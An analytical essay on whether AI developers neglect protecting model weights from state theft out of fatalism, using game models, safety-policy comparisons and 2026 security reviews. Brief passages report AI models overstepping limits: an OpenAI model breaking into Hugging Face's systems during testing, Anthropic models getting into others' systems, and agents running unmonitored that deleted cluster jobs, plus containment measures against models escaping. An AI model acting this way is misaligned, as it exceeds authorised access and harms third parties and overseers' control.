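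A prediction of theft can also help prevent the theft. Suppose an adviser warns of a 90% chance of theft, the company puts high effort into security, and two years pass without a theft. Somebody will probably say the adviser exaggerated, although the warning may have been correct when given and useful because the company acted on it. In a footnote, Merton calls such predictions "suicidal" prophecies.

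Real managers would seldom be sure whether effort works. Alexander of Aphrodisias, a later critic of the Stoics, had an argument for people who are unsure, which Hildebrandt considers better than Alexander's other arguments. He argued that it is safer to believe we have a choice. If fate settles everything and we wrongly think we have a choice, we lose nothing, because we were always going to do what we did. If we do have a choice and wrongly think fate settles everything, we may fail to do things we ought to have done.

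A company, by contrast, loses money on security that turns out to be useless, but similar reasoning still applies to the model. Let r be the probability that high effort cuts the risk from 0.9 to 0.5, and suppose that otherwise it does nothing. The expected saving is r × $4 billion, which is more than the $1 billion cost whenever r is above one quarter. Managers who are 70% sure that effort is useless should therefore still make it, and they would have to be more than 75% sure to justify doing less.

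### What the critics have to prove

A theft cannot be both inevitable and the result of a self-fulfilling prophecy. If more effort to prevent it would have changed the odds, the theft was not inevitable, and the people who said it was were wrong. If more effort would have changed nothing, they were right, but their belief did not cause the theft, even if they did little to stop it.

Critics of fatalism need evidence that security efforts make theft less likely. Merton shows only that a belief can sometimes bring about what it predicts. A company's low spending isn't evidence either, since spending little would be sensible if defence were hopeless. Fatalists also need evidence, and general remarks about how easy it is to attack computers are not enough. Schneier (2017), in *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations*, thinks that attack is usually easier than defence on the internet,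 but that the balance in governments' own operations is more even than most people believe.

The size of the effect matters too. If high effort cut the risk only from 0.9 to 0.85, it would save an expected $0.5 billion and cost $1 billion. Fatalism would then be self-fulfilling in that it made theft slightly more likely, but the company would still be right to choose low effort. In this example, the critics have to show that high effort reduces the risk by more than 0.1.

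The charge that fatalism is an excuse is also hard to reconcile with the charge that it is self-fulfilling. Biggs raises a similar problem with Merton's main example, racial discrimination in the United States. Merton argued that white Americans gave black Americans a poor education because they thought them less intelligent, and then took the results as proof. Biggs suspects that the belief was more of a rationalisation for hatred and fear, and asks whether white Americans would have paid for equal schools if they had changed their minds about intelligence. Similarly, managers at AI companies might refuse to adopt strong security even if they became convinced that it works, because it slows research. In that case their fatalism is only an excuse, and correcting it would not improve security.

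A company may choose weak security even without being fatalistic about theft. Suppose most of the harm from a theft falls on other people, so the company loses only $2 billion instead of $10 billion. The high effort then saves it 0.4 × $2 billion = $0.8 billion, which is less than the effort costs. Managers who knew the true probabilities and cared only about the company's own losses would still choose the low effort. In that case weak security is mainly a problem of incentives, and more optimism about defence would not solve it.

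But both charges can be true of the same company if they apply to different people. An executive who wants to save money may say that nobody can stop a state, and directors who sincerely believe this may approve a smaller budget. Biggs counts such cases as self-fulfilling prophecies, because somebody can gain by spreading a false belief as long as others believe it. He also notes that false beliefs last longer when people accept them on an expert's authority. Few directors can check for themselves what a state attacker could do.

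### How the belief could weaken a company

Expecting theft can lead a company to spend less on security. The money could also buy chips or researchers, and a manager who thinks extra protection is useless against the most dangerous attacker will usually prefer those. This can leave the company more exposed to weaker attackers too, because much of what would slow down a state also helps against criminals and dishonest employees. A leading intelligence service may get in anyway, but that is a bad reason to put off a repair that would keep out less capable attackers.

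Fatalism could also drive away the security engineers a company most needs. Palmer thought that good engineering requires believing that a real solution is possible, and urged security engineers to leave dysfunctional organisations for better ones. A company that tells applicants their work will probably make no difference is likely to lose some of the best ones. Its security spending will then achieve less, which will seem to confirm the fatalism.

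Low expectations may also affect the people who stay. Biggs cites experiments in the Israeli army in which researchers led instructors to believe that certain trainees were especially promising. On average, these trainees outperformed the others by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect. Training recruits is very different from stopping spies, and the experiments tested high expectations rather than low ones. Still, a security team whose managers expect it to fail may well get less challenging work and less support.

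Outside the company, fatalism weakens the pressure that Green thought necessary. A board that regards theft by a state as unavoidable has no reason to set a target for preventing it, or to ask why the company missed one. A government that agrees will be reluctant to require protection against such theft or help pay for it. Without that help, strong security stays too expensive for a single company, so people who say companies can't afford it can help to keep that true. Rival developers' weak security may also reduce the value of a company's own efforts, even if nobody at that company is a fatalist.

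Delay is the most worrying of these effects because it can make a false belief true. Suppose that in 2026 a company could still cut its risk of theft to 0.5 by starting on the buildings and chips for SL5, which take years, but its managers don't start because they think nothing will help. In 2028 the company trains a model that a state badly wants, and the managers change their minds and offer the security team any amount of money. By then the team can perhaps get the risk from 0.9 down to 0.85, so the belief that nothing will help has become nearly true. This case is much closer to Merton's bank than that of a company that could have improved its security at any time.

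Merton doubted that telling people the truth would be enough to break such circles, and put more faith in changing institutions. An average of 2,276 American banks suspended operations each year around the crash of 1929, compared with 28 a year in the twelve years after the federal government began to insure deposits and passed other banking laws. The economy also recovered, and Biggs's evidence suggests that runs were only part of the trouble. But insured depositors no longer had to decide whether to believe a rumour, because their money was safe either way. A rule that made developers start on the slow parts of SL5 would have a similar advantage, because they would have to begin even if their managers thought the work was hopeless.

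## Is one developer's security worth paying for if its rivals are easy to rob?

A company can be confident that strong security would protect its own weights and still not pay for it, because a thief who fails there could steal a similar model from a rival. In the notation used earlier, extra effort lowers p(e) for the company's own model but hardly changes the chance that the thief gets a similar model somewhere. The argument only requires expecting other companies' security to be weak, so someone who isn't a fatalist about defence can make it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory) have all written some version of it into their safety policies.

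### How the policies treat rivals

Google DeepMind (2025) called security "a collective-action problem" in the February update to its safety framework, because one developer's measures benefit society much less if others don't adopt them. It also warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other companies adopted something similar. By September it had dropped this warning, but its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) still said the measures would protect society only if every relevant organisation took them.

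The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) recommends a security level for each dangerous capability. For models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, it recommends "SL2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. For models that have substantially sped up AI research, it recommends SL3. For a model that could replace any team of Google's AI researchers at about the same cost, it recommends SL4, but says this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". The company may also accept less than the recommended level, for example if its security matches or exceeds that of similar models. It doesn't specify whether its security has to match that of the best protected of these models or the worst. If matching the worst is enough, three companies could all stay at SL2, and each could call its security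 adequate by comparison with the other two.

OpenAI attached more conditions. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its safeguards against a particular danger if another developer builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it. OpenAI must still be more protective than the other developer and share information to validate that it is. Critics objected to the line "we may adjust our requirements" in the announcement, according to Fortune (2025), although OpenAI listed the conditions in the next sentence.

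In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a test (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the April 2025 version to rate the hacking ability of its new model, Astra.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out which safeguards its models need. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces the policy's clause on rivals to 2023, when the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, in which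 case Anthropic would also argue to the US government for regulation. Apart from this exception, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required protection against theft by states for any model that could dramatically speed up AI development.

Anthropic used to begin with a high level of protection that it could lower if rivals did less. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, reversed this. According to Williams and Freund, the company now begins with a lower level and will go higher only if others do or if it has a clear lead. In version 3.4 (2026), Anthropic promises to keep its current "ASL-3" protections whatever its rivals do, but these are not meant to stop state programmes that target the company. SL4 appears only among its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Anthropic has also promised a serious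 effort to match a rival's better safeguards if it has strong evidence of them and the cost is comparable.

### Why each developer waits

Economists call this problem interdependent security. In 2003, Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal analysed it using two airlines deciding whether to screen checked bags. Screening costs an airline c and removes the probability p that one of its own passengers checks in a bomb. But bags also arrive from the other airline without a second check, and if that airline doesn't screen, one of them contains a bomb with probability q. Losing the plane costs L. Screening is worth pL to an airline if the other one screens too, but only p(1 − q)L if it doesn't, because a transferred bomb might destroy the plane anyway. When c lies between these two amounts, each airline does best to copy the other, so they may both screen or both decide not to.

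The comparison is imperfect. A rival's weak security makes protecting a developer's own weights less useful to the rest of the world, but it doesn't usually make them easier to steal. This situation is closer to the "weakest-link" case that the economist Jack Hirshleifer described in 1983, in which each resident of a low-lying island builds a dyke along one stretch of the coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so raising any of the others achieves nothing.

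Suppose that three developers have equally good models and that a thief tries to rob all of them but needs only one success. Each attempt has a 0.9 chance of success against weak security and a 0.3 chance against strong security, independently of the others. If k developers are strong, the chance that at least one loses its weights is 1 − 0.7ᵏ × 0.1³⁻ᵏ. A theft does $20 billion of harm to the world, however many models the thief gets, and strong security costs each developer an extra $1 billion. (The figures are only for illustration.)

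| Developers with strong security | Chance that at least one is robbed | Expected harm avoided by the latest to improve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | – |
| One | 0.993 | $0.12 billion |
| Two | 0.951 | $0.84 billion |
| Three | 0.657 | $5.88 billion |

Each improvement makes it seven times as likely that the thief fails everywhere, so each avoids seven times as much harm as the one before. All three together would cost $3 billion and avoid $6.84 billion of harm, which is a good bargain. But the first would cost $1 billion and avoid only $0.12 billion of harm, and the second would also avoid less than it cost.

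The solution depends on how much of the harm each developer cares about. If each cares about all of it, the third will gladly pay for better security once the other two have, so a promise from each to improve if the others do would be enough, as long as they trust one another. If each cares about only a tenth of the harm, the last to improve would be spending $1 billion to avoid harm it values at $0.59 billion. It would rather stay weak even if it knew that both rivals were strong, and only a rule or a subsidy would change its mind.

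In the first case, the belief that rivals' security will stay weak can be self-fulfilling, like the rumour about Merton's bank. If all three developers act on it, all three have weak security, and each has responded sensibly to the others. But the companies openly describe this as a collective action problem, so it may not meet Biggs's condition that some of those involved overlook their own part in the outcome.

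Clauses about rivals could also erode good security one developer at a time. If all three developers start out strong and one lets its security slip, the chance of a theft rises from 0.657 to 0.951. The second can then point to a weak rival and argue that weakening its own security would add only 0.042. If the third did the same, that would add only 0.006. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival would keep it from dropping to the rival's level, but Google DeepMind's test of matching similar models might not prevent such a drop.

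### Where the example misleads

The example's result depends heavily on the assumption that the three models are equally good. Suppose instead that stealing the leader's model does $20 billion of harm, while stealing only a follower's does $4 billion. With weak security everywhere, the expected harm is about $18.4 billion. If only the leader improves its security, this falls to about $8.8 billion, so the leader's $1 billion is well spent even though both rivals are still easy to rob. If the two followers also improve theirs, they spend another $2 billion and the expected harm falls only to about $7.4 billion.

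Anthropic's willingness to do more when it has a clear lead fits this result. The excuse is weakest for the company with the best model, especially if it keeps that model for its own research and no rival has an equivalent. A developer that tells investors it is far ahead can't easily tell critics that a thief could get an equally good model from a rival.

The number of developers matters too. If ten developers had equally good models and strong security, a thief who tried to steal all ten would still get at least one with a probability of 0.972. Security at this level can therefore keep a capability from a state only while few companies have it.

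The value of one developer's security also depends on the thief. One state may have recruited an employee at a single company and have no way into the others. Against that thief, the company's improvement cuts the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.3 whatever its rivals do. Several states and criminal groups may also want models, and a second thief with a copy does further harm. In the example, the expected number of successful thefts falls from 2.7 to 2.1, then to 1.5 and 0.9, as each developer improves, so by this measure each improvement helps equally. However, a thief with the resources for only one attempt would pick a weak target, and the chance of a theft would stay at 0.9 until all three developers were strong. For the world, that is Hirshleifer's weakest-link case, but the company that improves first may find its security worth paying for because it sends the thief to a rival.

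A company has its own business to protect as well. If losing its weights would cost it $2 billion in sales and reputation, strong security saves it 0.6 × $2 billion = $1.2 billion, which pays for the effort without counting any of the harm to others. (The saving would be smaller if a rival's stolen model had already taken the same customers.)

Companies sometimes invest in security before their rivals do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the steps the company took after the Hugging Face break-in, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and began to isolate risky research work from the internet. It also introduced monitoring that takes roughly 20% of the computing power of the work it monitors. It reported "great cost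 and delays to frontier research". These measures are only indirect evidence about the protection of weights, because they were mainly meant to stop OpenAI's own models from getting out rather than to keep spies away.

### Rules, research and proof

Common rules would break the deadlock most directly, because no developer would have to guess what the others will do. All three companies favour something of the kind. Google DeepMind has called for common industry standards. Anthropic wants third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) asked governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic seems to be doing less to get stronger regulation than its own reasoning implies it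 should. The other two can fairly be judged the same way, since a developer that sincerely thinks its security is wasted unless its rivals are secure too should be lobbying hard for a rule that binds them all.

Shared research would also help, because one developer that works out how to serve a large model from a nearly sealed data centre can tell the others how. Hirshleifer contrasted the weakest link with the "best shot", where only the greatest single effort counts, and security research is partly like that. In the example, a method that cut the cost of strong security from $1 billion to $0.1 billion would make strong security worthwhile even for the first developer to adopt it, as long as that developer cared about all the harm. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had launched its planned "moonshot" projects, which look for unusual ways to withstand the best-resourced attackers.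 The results would do the most good if Anthropic shared them with its competitors.

Promises that depend on what rivals do are harder to use, because a developer cannot easily prove how secure it is. Publishing the details of its defences helps attackers. A long record without a known theft proves little, because thefts can go unnoticed. Hired hackers can find holes in a system, but if they find none, an intelligence service still might.

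The companies also lack an exact common scale for security. Google DeepMind says it follows the goals of RAND's levels, not the specific measures listed under them, and RAND cautioned that its lists were neither a complete standard nor a system for checking compliance. Two companies could therefore both claim SL3 and have quite different defences. That makes it hard to apply any test that requires "comparable" safeguards or "strong evidence" of better ones.

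Companies hear mostly bad news about each other's security, because break-ins like Hacktron's at OpenAI get reported while foiled attacks usually stay secret. Each company may therefore think its rivals' security is weaker than it is, and that belief keeps the company from improving its own.

An outside inspector could avoid part of this problem by examining the defences in confidence and publishing only a verdict. Anthropic suggests that auditors and standards bodies could do this before governments step in, and OpenAI supports independent assessments. Practice lags behind these proposals. Williams and Freund pointed out in March 2026 that Anthropic largely set its own goals and judged its own progress, with independent review only under narrow conditions. The next month, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose its directors, the power to request external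 reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that company's latest framework, welcomes the SL2+ standard but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

Inspectors could check some security measures much more easily than a developer's overall level of security. They could measure how fast data can leave a building, or count the employees who can reach the weights, without learning anything about how the model works. Rivals could start by agreeing on measures like these. A developer would then know that the others had at least paid for the same limits on outgoing data, even if nobody knew whether those limits would stop a state from stealing the weights.

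## Do AI developers in fact protect their weights less because they expect theft?

OpenAI and Anthropic protect their weights well enough to keep out most criminals, but probably not a determined state. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews put both companies at or just below SL3, the middle of RAND's five levels. Fatalism could explain this, because managers who think nothing can stop a state have no reason to pay for more security. But several other motives would lead to the same result, and we would need evidence of what the companies did as the danger grew to tell which was responsible.

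### The reviews of December 2026

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not independently verify its report. Brianna Rosen, formerly of the White House National Security Council, has examined both companies' security and told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' spending on security did not match the dangers they describe. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes her as saying that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

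Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is reasonable, since outsiders may miss defences that a company keeps secret, though they may also miss weaknesses. But it doesn't fully answer Rosen. SL3 should withstand an employee with access to the weights, and Anthropic's published standard excludes many such employees from the threats it covers. Unless the company does more than it promises, it falls short of SL3 on that point. Anthropic itself acknowledged a larger gap. As Faisal notes, it wrote in August that its safeguards did not cover state attackers using new chains of zero-days, and that no frontier developer could yet stop them.

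*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the security of frontier companies slightly higher, as "broadly equivalent" to SL3, but the difference hardly matters against a state attacker.

Other developers are harder to judge than Anthropic, which may not be typical but has published both a list of its controls and a list of the attackers it doesn't claim to stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with such policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the policies usually cover information security. But a policy sets out what a company intends. Google DeepMind's recommended security levels, for example, don't show whether the company has reached them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised Meta's framework as relatively comprehensive but criticized it for requiring safeguards too late. It also criticized xAI, Elon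 Musk's AI company, for setting numerical limits without specifying what it would do when a model crossed one. These criticisms concern the companies' rules and reveal little about how well either company guards its weights.

### Whom Anthropic's standard leaves out

In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 Security Standard to a model, it narrowed the standard. The earlier version had covered theft by the company's own employees, but the new one excluded "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) defines this group to include anyone in the company who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer could therefore qualify, not just the trained spies the phrase suggests. Anthropic doesn't say how many people meet the definition. If most of its researchers can request access,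 the exclusion covers most of the people best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic narrowed the set of attackers it promised to withstand just before the promise fell due, but it did not announce that it was removing any protection. The timing looks bad, and the change is the closest thing on the public record to a developer giving up on a threat. Anthropic may have concluded that insiders were impossible to stop, that stopping them would get in the researchers' way, or that it couldn't finish the work before the model's release, and the change alone doesn't show which.

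The February report also leaves out state programmes that specifically target the company, and about ten other groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days. Criminals, activists, corporate spies and less privileged insiders remain in scope. Against them Anthropic lists ten controls. Four deal with stolen logins:

- Employees log in with physical security keys, which a fake login page can't capture.
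- Only devices that the company manages and has approved can reach the weights.
- Staff with special privileges in the cloud have to log in again every hour.
- Sensitive systems refuse requests from unapproved network locations, so a stolen login is useless on the thief's own computer.

The other six limit what an attacker could do after getting in. Employees' devices run only approved software, and a second employee has to approve any request for access to the weights. Anthropic separates sensitive parts of its network from the rest, caps how fast data can leave them, stops anyone from saving weights to outside storage, and collects its logs in one place, where software searches them for unusual activity.

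Several of these controls would also hinder a spy. Anthropic says it leaves spies out because stopping them takes "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved", which implies that investing more than it does now would help.

The company published its second risk report in August 2026. According to a security specialist's blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the appendix on weights lists the same ten controls as the first report, and the company withheld caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Readers therefore can't tell whether any control grew stronger or weaker between the two reports.

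Anthropic also gave three reasons why it expects the task to get harder. It keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies, so attackers have more places to try. AI models are improving faster than defences, which helps skilled attackers. Theft also becomes more attractive as the company closes easier routes to its models' abilities, for example by checking customers more strictly and making distillation harder.

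All three trends raise p(e), the chance of theft, for any given effort e. A company that expects them and keeps its effort constant should expect to become less secure. Fatalism would be one reason to accept that. Another company with the same forecast might increase its effort to keep its chance of theft from rising.

### Break-ins that stopped short of the weights

In 2026 outsiders got unauthorised access to systems at both companies. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how Hacktron, a small Indian start-up, took over two OpenAI employee accounts in July with the help of a rival's AI. The break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao (2026) in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. Companies run such programmes so that outsiders find their weaknesses before criminals do.

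This episode therefore doesn't clearly support either side. Three people with a commercial model are a far weaker attacker than the ten professionals whom SL3 should hold off for months, so their success suggests that OpenAI's outer defences were weak. But a company that believed defence was pointless would have no use for a programme that looks for security holes. As far as is known, the three gained control only of staff accounts, and the weights should have further protection beyond those.

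According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at firms that label data for the company exploited a flaw in April 2026 to get a key to its models. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. The company shut off access within 90 minutes of finding out. The contractors could query the model but did not get its weights or any customer data.

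The Anthropic case began with a supplier, as did the theft of the F-35 designs. The Anthropic case and Hacktron's break-in suggest that getting past an AI company's outer defences is easier than the companies would like. Neither shows how hard the weights are to steal, because friendly researchers usually stop once they have proved their point, and the contractors apparently wanted only to use the model. A state would go further and try to keep its involvement secret afterwards.

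### Signs of effort

Anthropic's largest known security effort began in early April 2026, when its security team directed the whole company to strengthen its defences, ahead of other work and even research where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the team had decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences because Mythos was now a worthwhile target for well-resourced attackers, AI agents were doing much more of the company's internal work, and new infrastructure was going up quickly.

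Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and it set its computing clusters to block any outgoing traffic that had not been allowed.

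Reducing the number of people with standing access narrows the gap left by the exclusion of May 2025, because those people are among the insiders whom the standard doesn't cover. The standard still doesn't cover anyone who can request temporary access. Blocking outgoing traffic would hinder any thief who gets into a cluster over the network, whether or not they work for a state.

AI developers have also been hiring from American intelligence, and OpenAI has hired from the CIA, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The chief executive of Strider, a firm that sells intelligence about state-backed threats, thinks that foreign states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Strider profits from this worry, but the hiring suggests that AI companies share it. People who have run spying operations know how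 a state would approach an employee, which is the kind of attack that ordinary security engineers know least about. Still, a few dozen salaries cost much less than rebuilding a data centre, and former officials can also help a company get along with the government.

Anthropic announced a more expensive step at the end of November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would delay pretraining, the first big stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). According to EconoTimes, the training will start in January 2027 at the earliest, and Anthropic will wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models for research. Amodei wrote that no particular incident had prompted the decision.

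Six weeks is most of the two-month lead that Zuckerberg has called "incredibly valuable". The delay probably sets Anthropic back by less than that, because its smaller-scale research continues. It is unclear how much of the delay will go towards protecting weights, since security at an AI company now includes keeping its own models from breaking out. The April effort had the same mixture of aims. Both episodes show that Anthropic will sometimes slow down for security, but not how much it will give up specifically to stop a foreign thief.

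### Four explanations for weak security

A company may neglect strong protection because it thinks the protection wouldn't work, because it would slow research too much, because other people would suffer most of the harm from a theft, or because the theft might never come to light. One inequality covers all four. Let H be the total harm from a theft, s the share of it that would fall on the company if the theft came to light, and d the chance that it would. Let Δ be the amount by which managers think extra effort would cut the chance of theft, and c the cost of that effort, including lost time. A company that looks only to its own interest makes the effort if

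Δ × d × s × H > c.

Suppose that H is $20 billion, s is 0.25, d is 0.8, Δ is 0.4 and c is $1 billion. The effort is then worth 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.25 × $20 billion = $1.6 billion to the company. This is more than c, so the company makes the effort. A large enough change in any one of these invented numbers would reverse the decision.

| Explanation | Change from the example | Value of the effort to the company | Cost | What would make it do more |
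|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatalism | Δ falls to 0.1 | $0.4 billion | $1 billion | Evidence that defence works |
| Cost in speed | c rises to $3 billion | $1.6 billion | $3 billion | Security that slows research less |
| Harm to others | s falls to 0.1 | $0.64 billion | $1 billion | Having to pay for the harm |
| Hidden theft | d falls to 0.3 | $0.6 billion | $1 billion | Better detection or outside inspection |

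An outsider sees the same weak security in every row, and so can't tell from an SL3 rating or a low security budget which explanation is right. The explanations differ in what would change the company's behaviour.

Fatalism and poor detection can also work together. Suppose that managers are only a little too pessimistic, with Δ at 0.3, and that the chance of a theft coming to light is 0.6. The effort is then worth 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.25 × $20 billion = $0.9 billion, slightly less than it costs. Restoring either number to its original value would raise this to $1.2 billion, more than the effort costs. In such a company, fatalism and poor detection would both make theft more likely, and neither would be the sole cause.

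### How well each explanation fits

No known document shows a developer cutting its security because it expects theft. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since budgets and board minutes are private, and a manager who had given up on stopping spies would be unlikely to say so publicly. Critics who accuse companies of fatalism are therefore inferring the motive from the weak security.

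Anthropic's actions in 2026 fit badly with a general belief that effort is useless. In April it decided that its model had become attractive to well-resourced attackers and moved people into security. A fatalist would have seen no reason to do more in response to the greater danger. But much of that work also protects against criminals and runaway AI agents, so managers could have approved all of it while privately thinking that a top intelligence service would get in anyway.

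Fatalism about states alone is harder to rule out. It would explain why Anthropic's standard stops where it does, and why two leading companies have security near a level that keeps out criminals but not governments. It fits less well with the hiring of former intelligence officers or with Anthropic's "moonshot" projects, because a company certain that nothing would stop a state would be wasting its money on both. But these programmes may be small, and an organisation can fund research into a problem that most of its managers consider hopeless.

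The explanation for weak security with the most direct support is that strong security slows research. Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and restricting employees' access, and Mehta notes that these measures could slow the development of models. Many of the controls that Anthropic lists take its staff only moments at a time, such as touching a security key or logging in again after an hour, but working in a nearly sealed building would interrupt them all day. The measures that slow research most also matter most against states, so a company that cared only about speed would leave out much the same measures as one that was fatalistic only about theft by states.

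Anthropic expects protecting its weights to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computing power from suppliers with uneven security, which it says gives it more places to defend. It could add that computing power more slowly, or only from suppliers whose security had caught up. A security team that seems to be losing to unstoppable attackers may be struggling mostly because its own company is growing so fast.

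But Anthropic has sometimes put security ahead of speed. It paused most new product features in the spring and has now postponed a large training run. Both measures were temporary, and the spring effort ended for each team once it had met its conditions, whereas SL5 would slow researchers for as long as they worked under it. This is what one would expect from a company that accepts temporary delays for security but resists a permanent slowdown.

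Neuberger's complaint fits the explanation that companies spend too little on security because some of the harm from theft would fall on others. If companies warn that stolen models could cause a catastrophe but spend as though they were protecting an ordinary trade secret, they may be counting only their own losses. Yet Anthropic gave up some revenue to protect other people when it kept its most capable hacking model from general release until it had safeguards ready. A company that cared nothing about harm to others might still do this to protect its reputation, because everyone would know whose model the hackers had used.

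Stolen weights are different in that respect because the theft may stay hidden. A spy service would have good reason to keep quiet, so the developer might never be blamed. A company can also know about a break-in that the public doesn't. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained information about the company's technology. The public learned of this only in 2024, when The New York Times reported it.

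Companies also overlook serious failures of their own. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a filter against biological misuse was off for eleven months, until April 2026, for all the outside workers who rate the company's models. The setting that turned off the filter also turned off the record of what it would have caught. In another case, an employee's AI agents deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. The damage was the only reason the company discovered that the agents had been running without monitoring. Neither failure involved theft, but a thief who copies a file damages nothing, and so would be harder to notice than those agents.

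Some of the companies' big security efforts followed public embarrassments, as we would expect if companies acted only on problems that were exposed. OpenAI tightened its controls after its model broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic rebuilt the defences around its tests after its own models got into other people's systems. But Anthropic's April effort began months before those incidents. Caps on outgoing data don't fit this pattern well either, since they make theft easier to notice, and a company that preferred not to know would have little reason to install them.

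The slowdown that security causes explains more of Anthropic's security record than fatalism does. That slowdown probably seems less worthwhile because the harm from theft would fall on others. There is less evidence about OpenAI, and hardly any about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

A government could learn much more by offering to pay for a sealed data centre and for the research time lost in moving there. A company held back by cost would probably accept, even if it expected most of the harm from a theft to fall on others. If a company still refused because it thought spies would get in anyway, that would be the first clear case of fatalism.

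## When a developer says it cannot stop a state, is that honesty or resignation?

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the requirement to protect its most dangerous future models from theft by states. It said one company might be unable to meet such a requirement alone, and cited RAND's remark that SL5 is "currently not possible". Critics who want companies to be frank about their weaknesses should welcome this admission if it is true, but a company that had given up on stopping spies could say the same thing.

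### What version 3.0 changed

According to Williams and Freund, the first version of Anthropic's scaling policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate security.

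Anthropic had described its ASL-3 safeguards in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), people generally took those higher levels to mean protecting the weights from state-backed programmes. Holden Karnofsky helped develop this kind of policy in 2023 and led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that one of its models would need protection from states within two years.

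In version 3.0 Anthropic listed what it plans to do whatever other companies do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. For models that can automate AI research, its own plans include "moonshot" security projects, central records of all important development work, and published reports on the risks. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding. Each developer should make a strong argument that stealing the weights would not make anyone, even a team backed by a leading state, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about SL4.

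Anthropic gave three reasons for the split: dangerous abilities had turned out to be hard to measure, so the evidence for collective action was weak; American politics had turned against regulation; and the highest requirements were very hard for one company to meet. It added that it could have defined the later levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy. A company looking for an excuse might well have preferred the loose definition, since few people would have noticed. Anthropic came closer to loosening its requirements in this way when it narrowed the ASL-3 standard in May 2025.

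### "Currently not possible"

RAND's remark is about the products and methods available in 2024. Just before listing its SL5 measures, RAND explains that nobody can defend an internet-connected system against a determined state "using off-the-shelf solutions and standard industry principles". Several of the measures therefore still have to be developed, but the list leaves out anything that would take novel research or might prove infeasible. One important missing piece is hardware that would let a model serve customers while its weights stay sealed inside, much like the tamper-resistant boxes where banks keep their cryptographic keys.

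RAND also thought a company would probably need help from the national security community, a point Anthropic quoted too. Some of the work could take years (five, according to SecurityWeek's account of the report). RAND advised organisations in a hurry to identify the measures that can't be rushed and start them immediately, alongside the easier ones.

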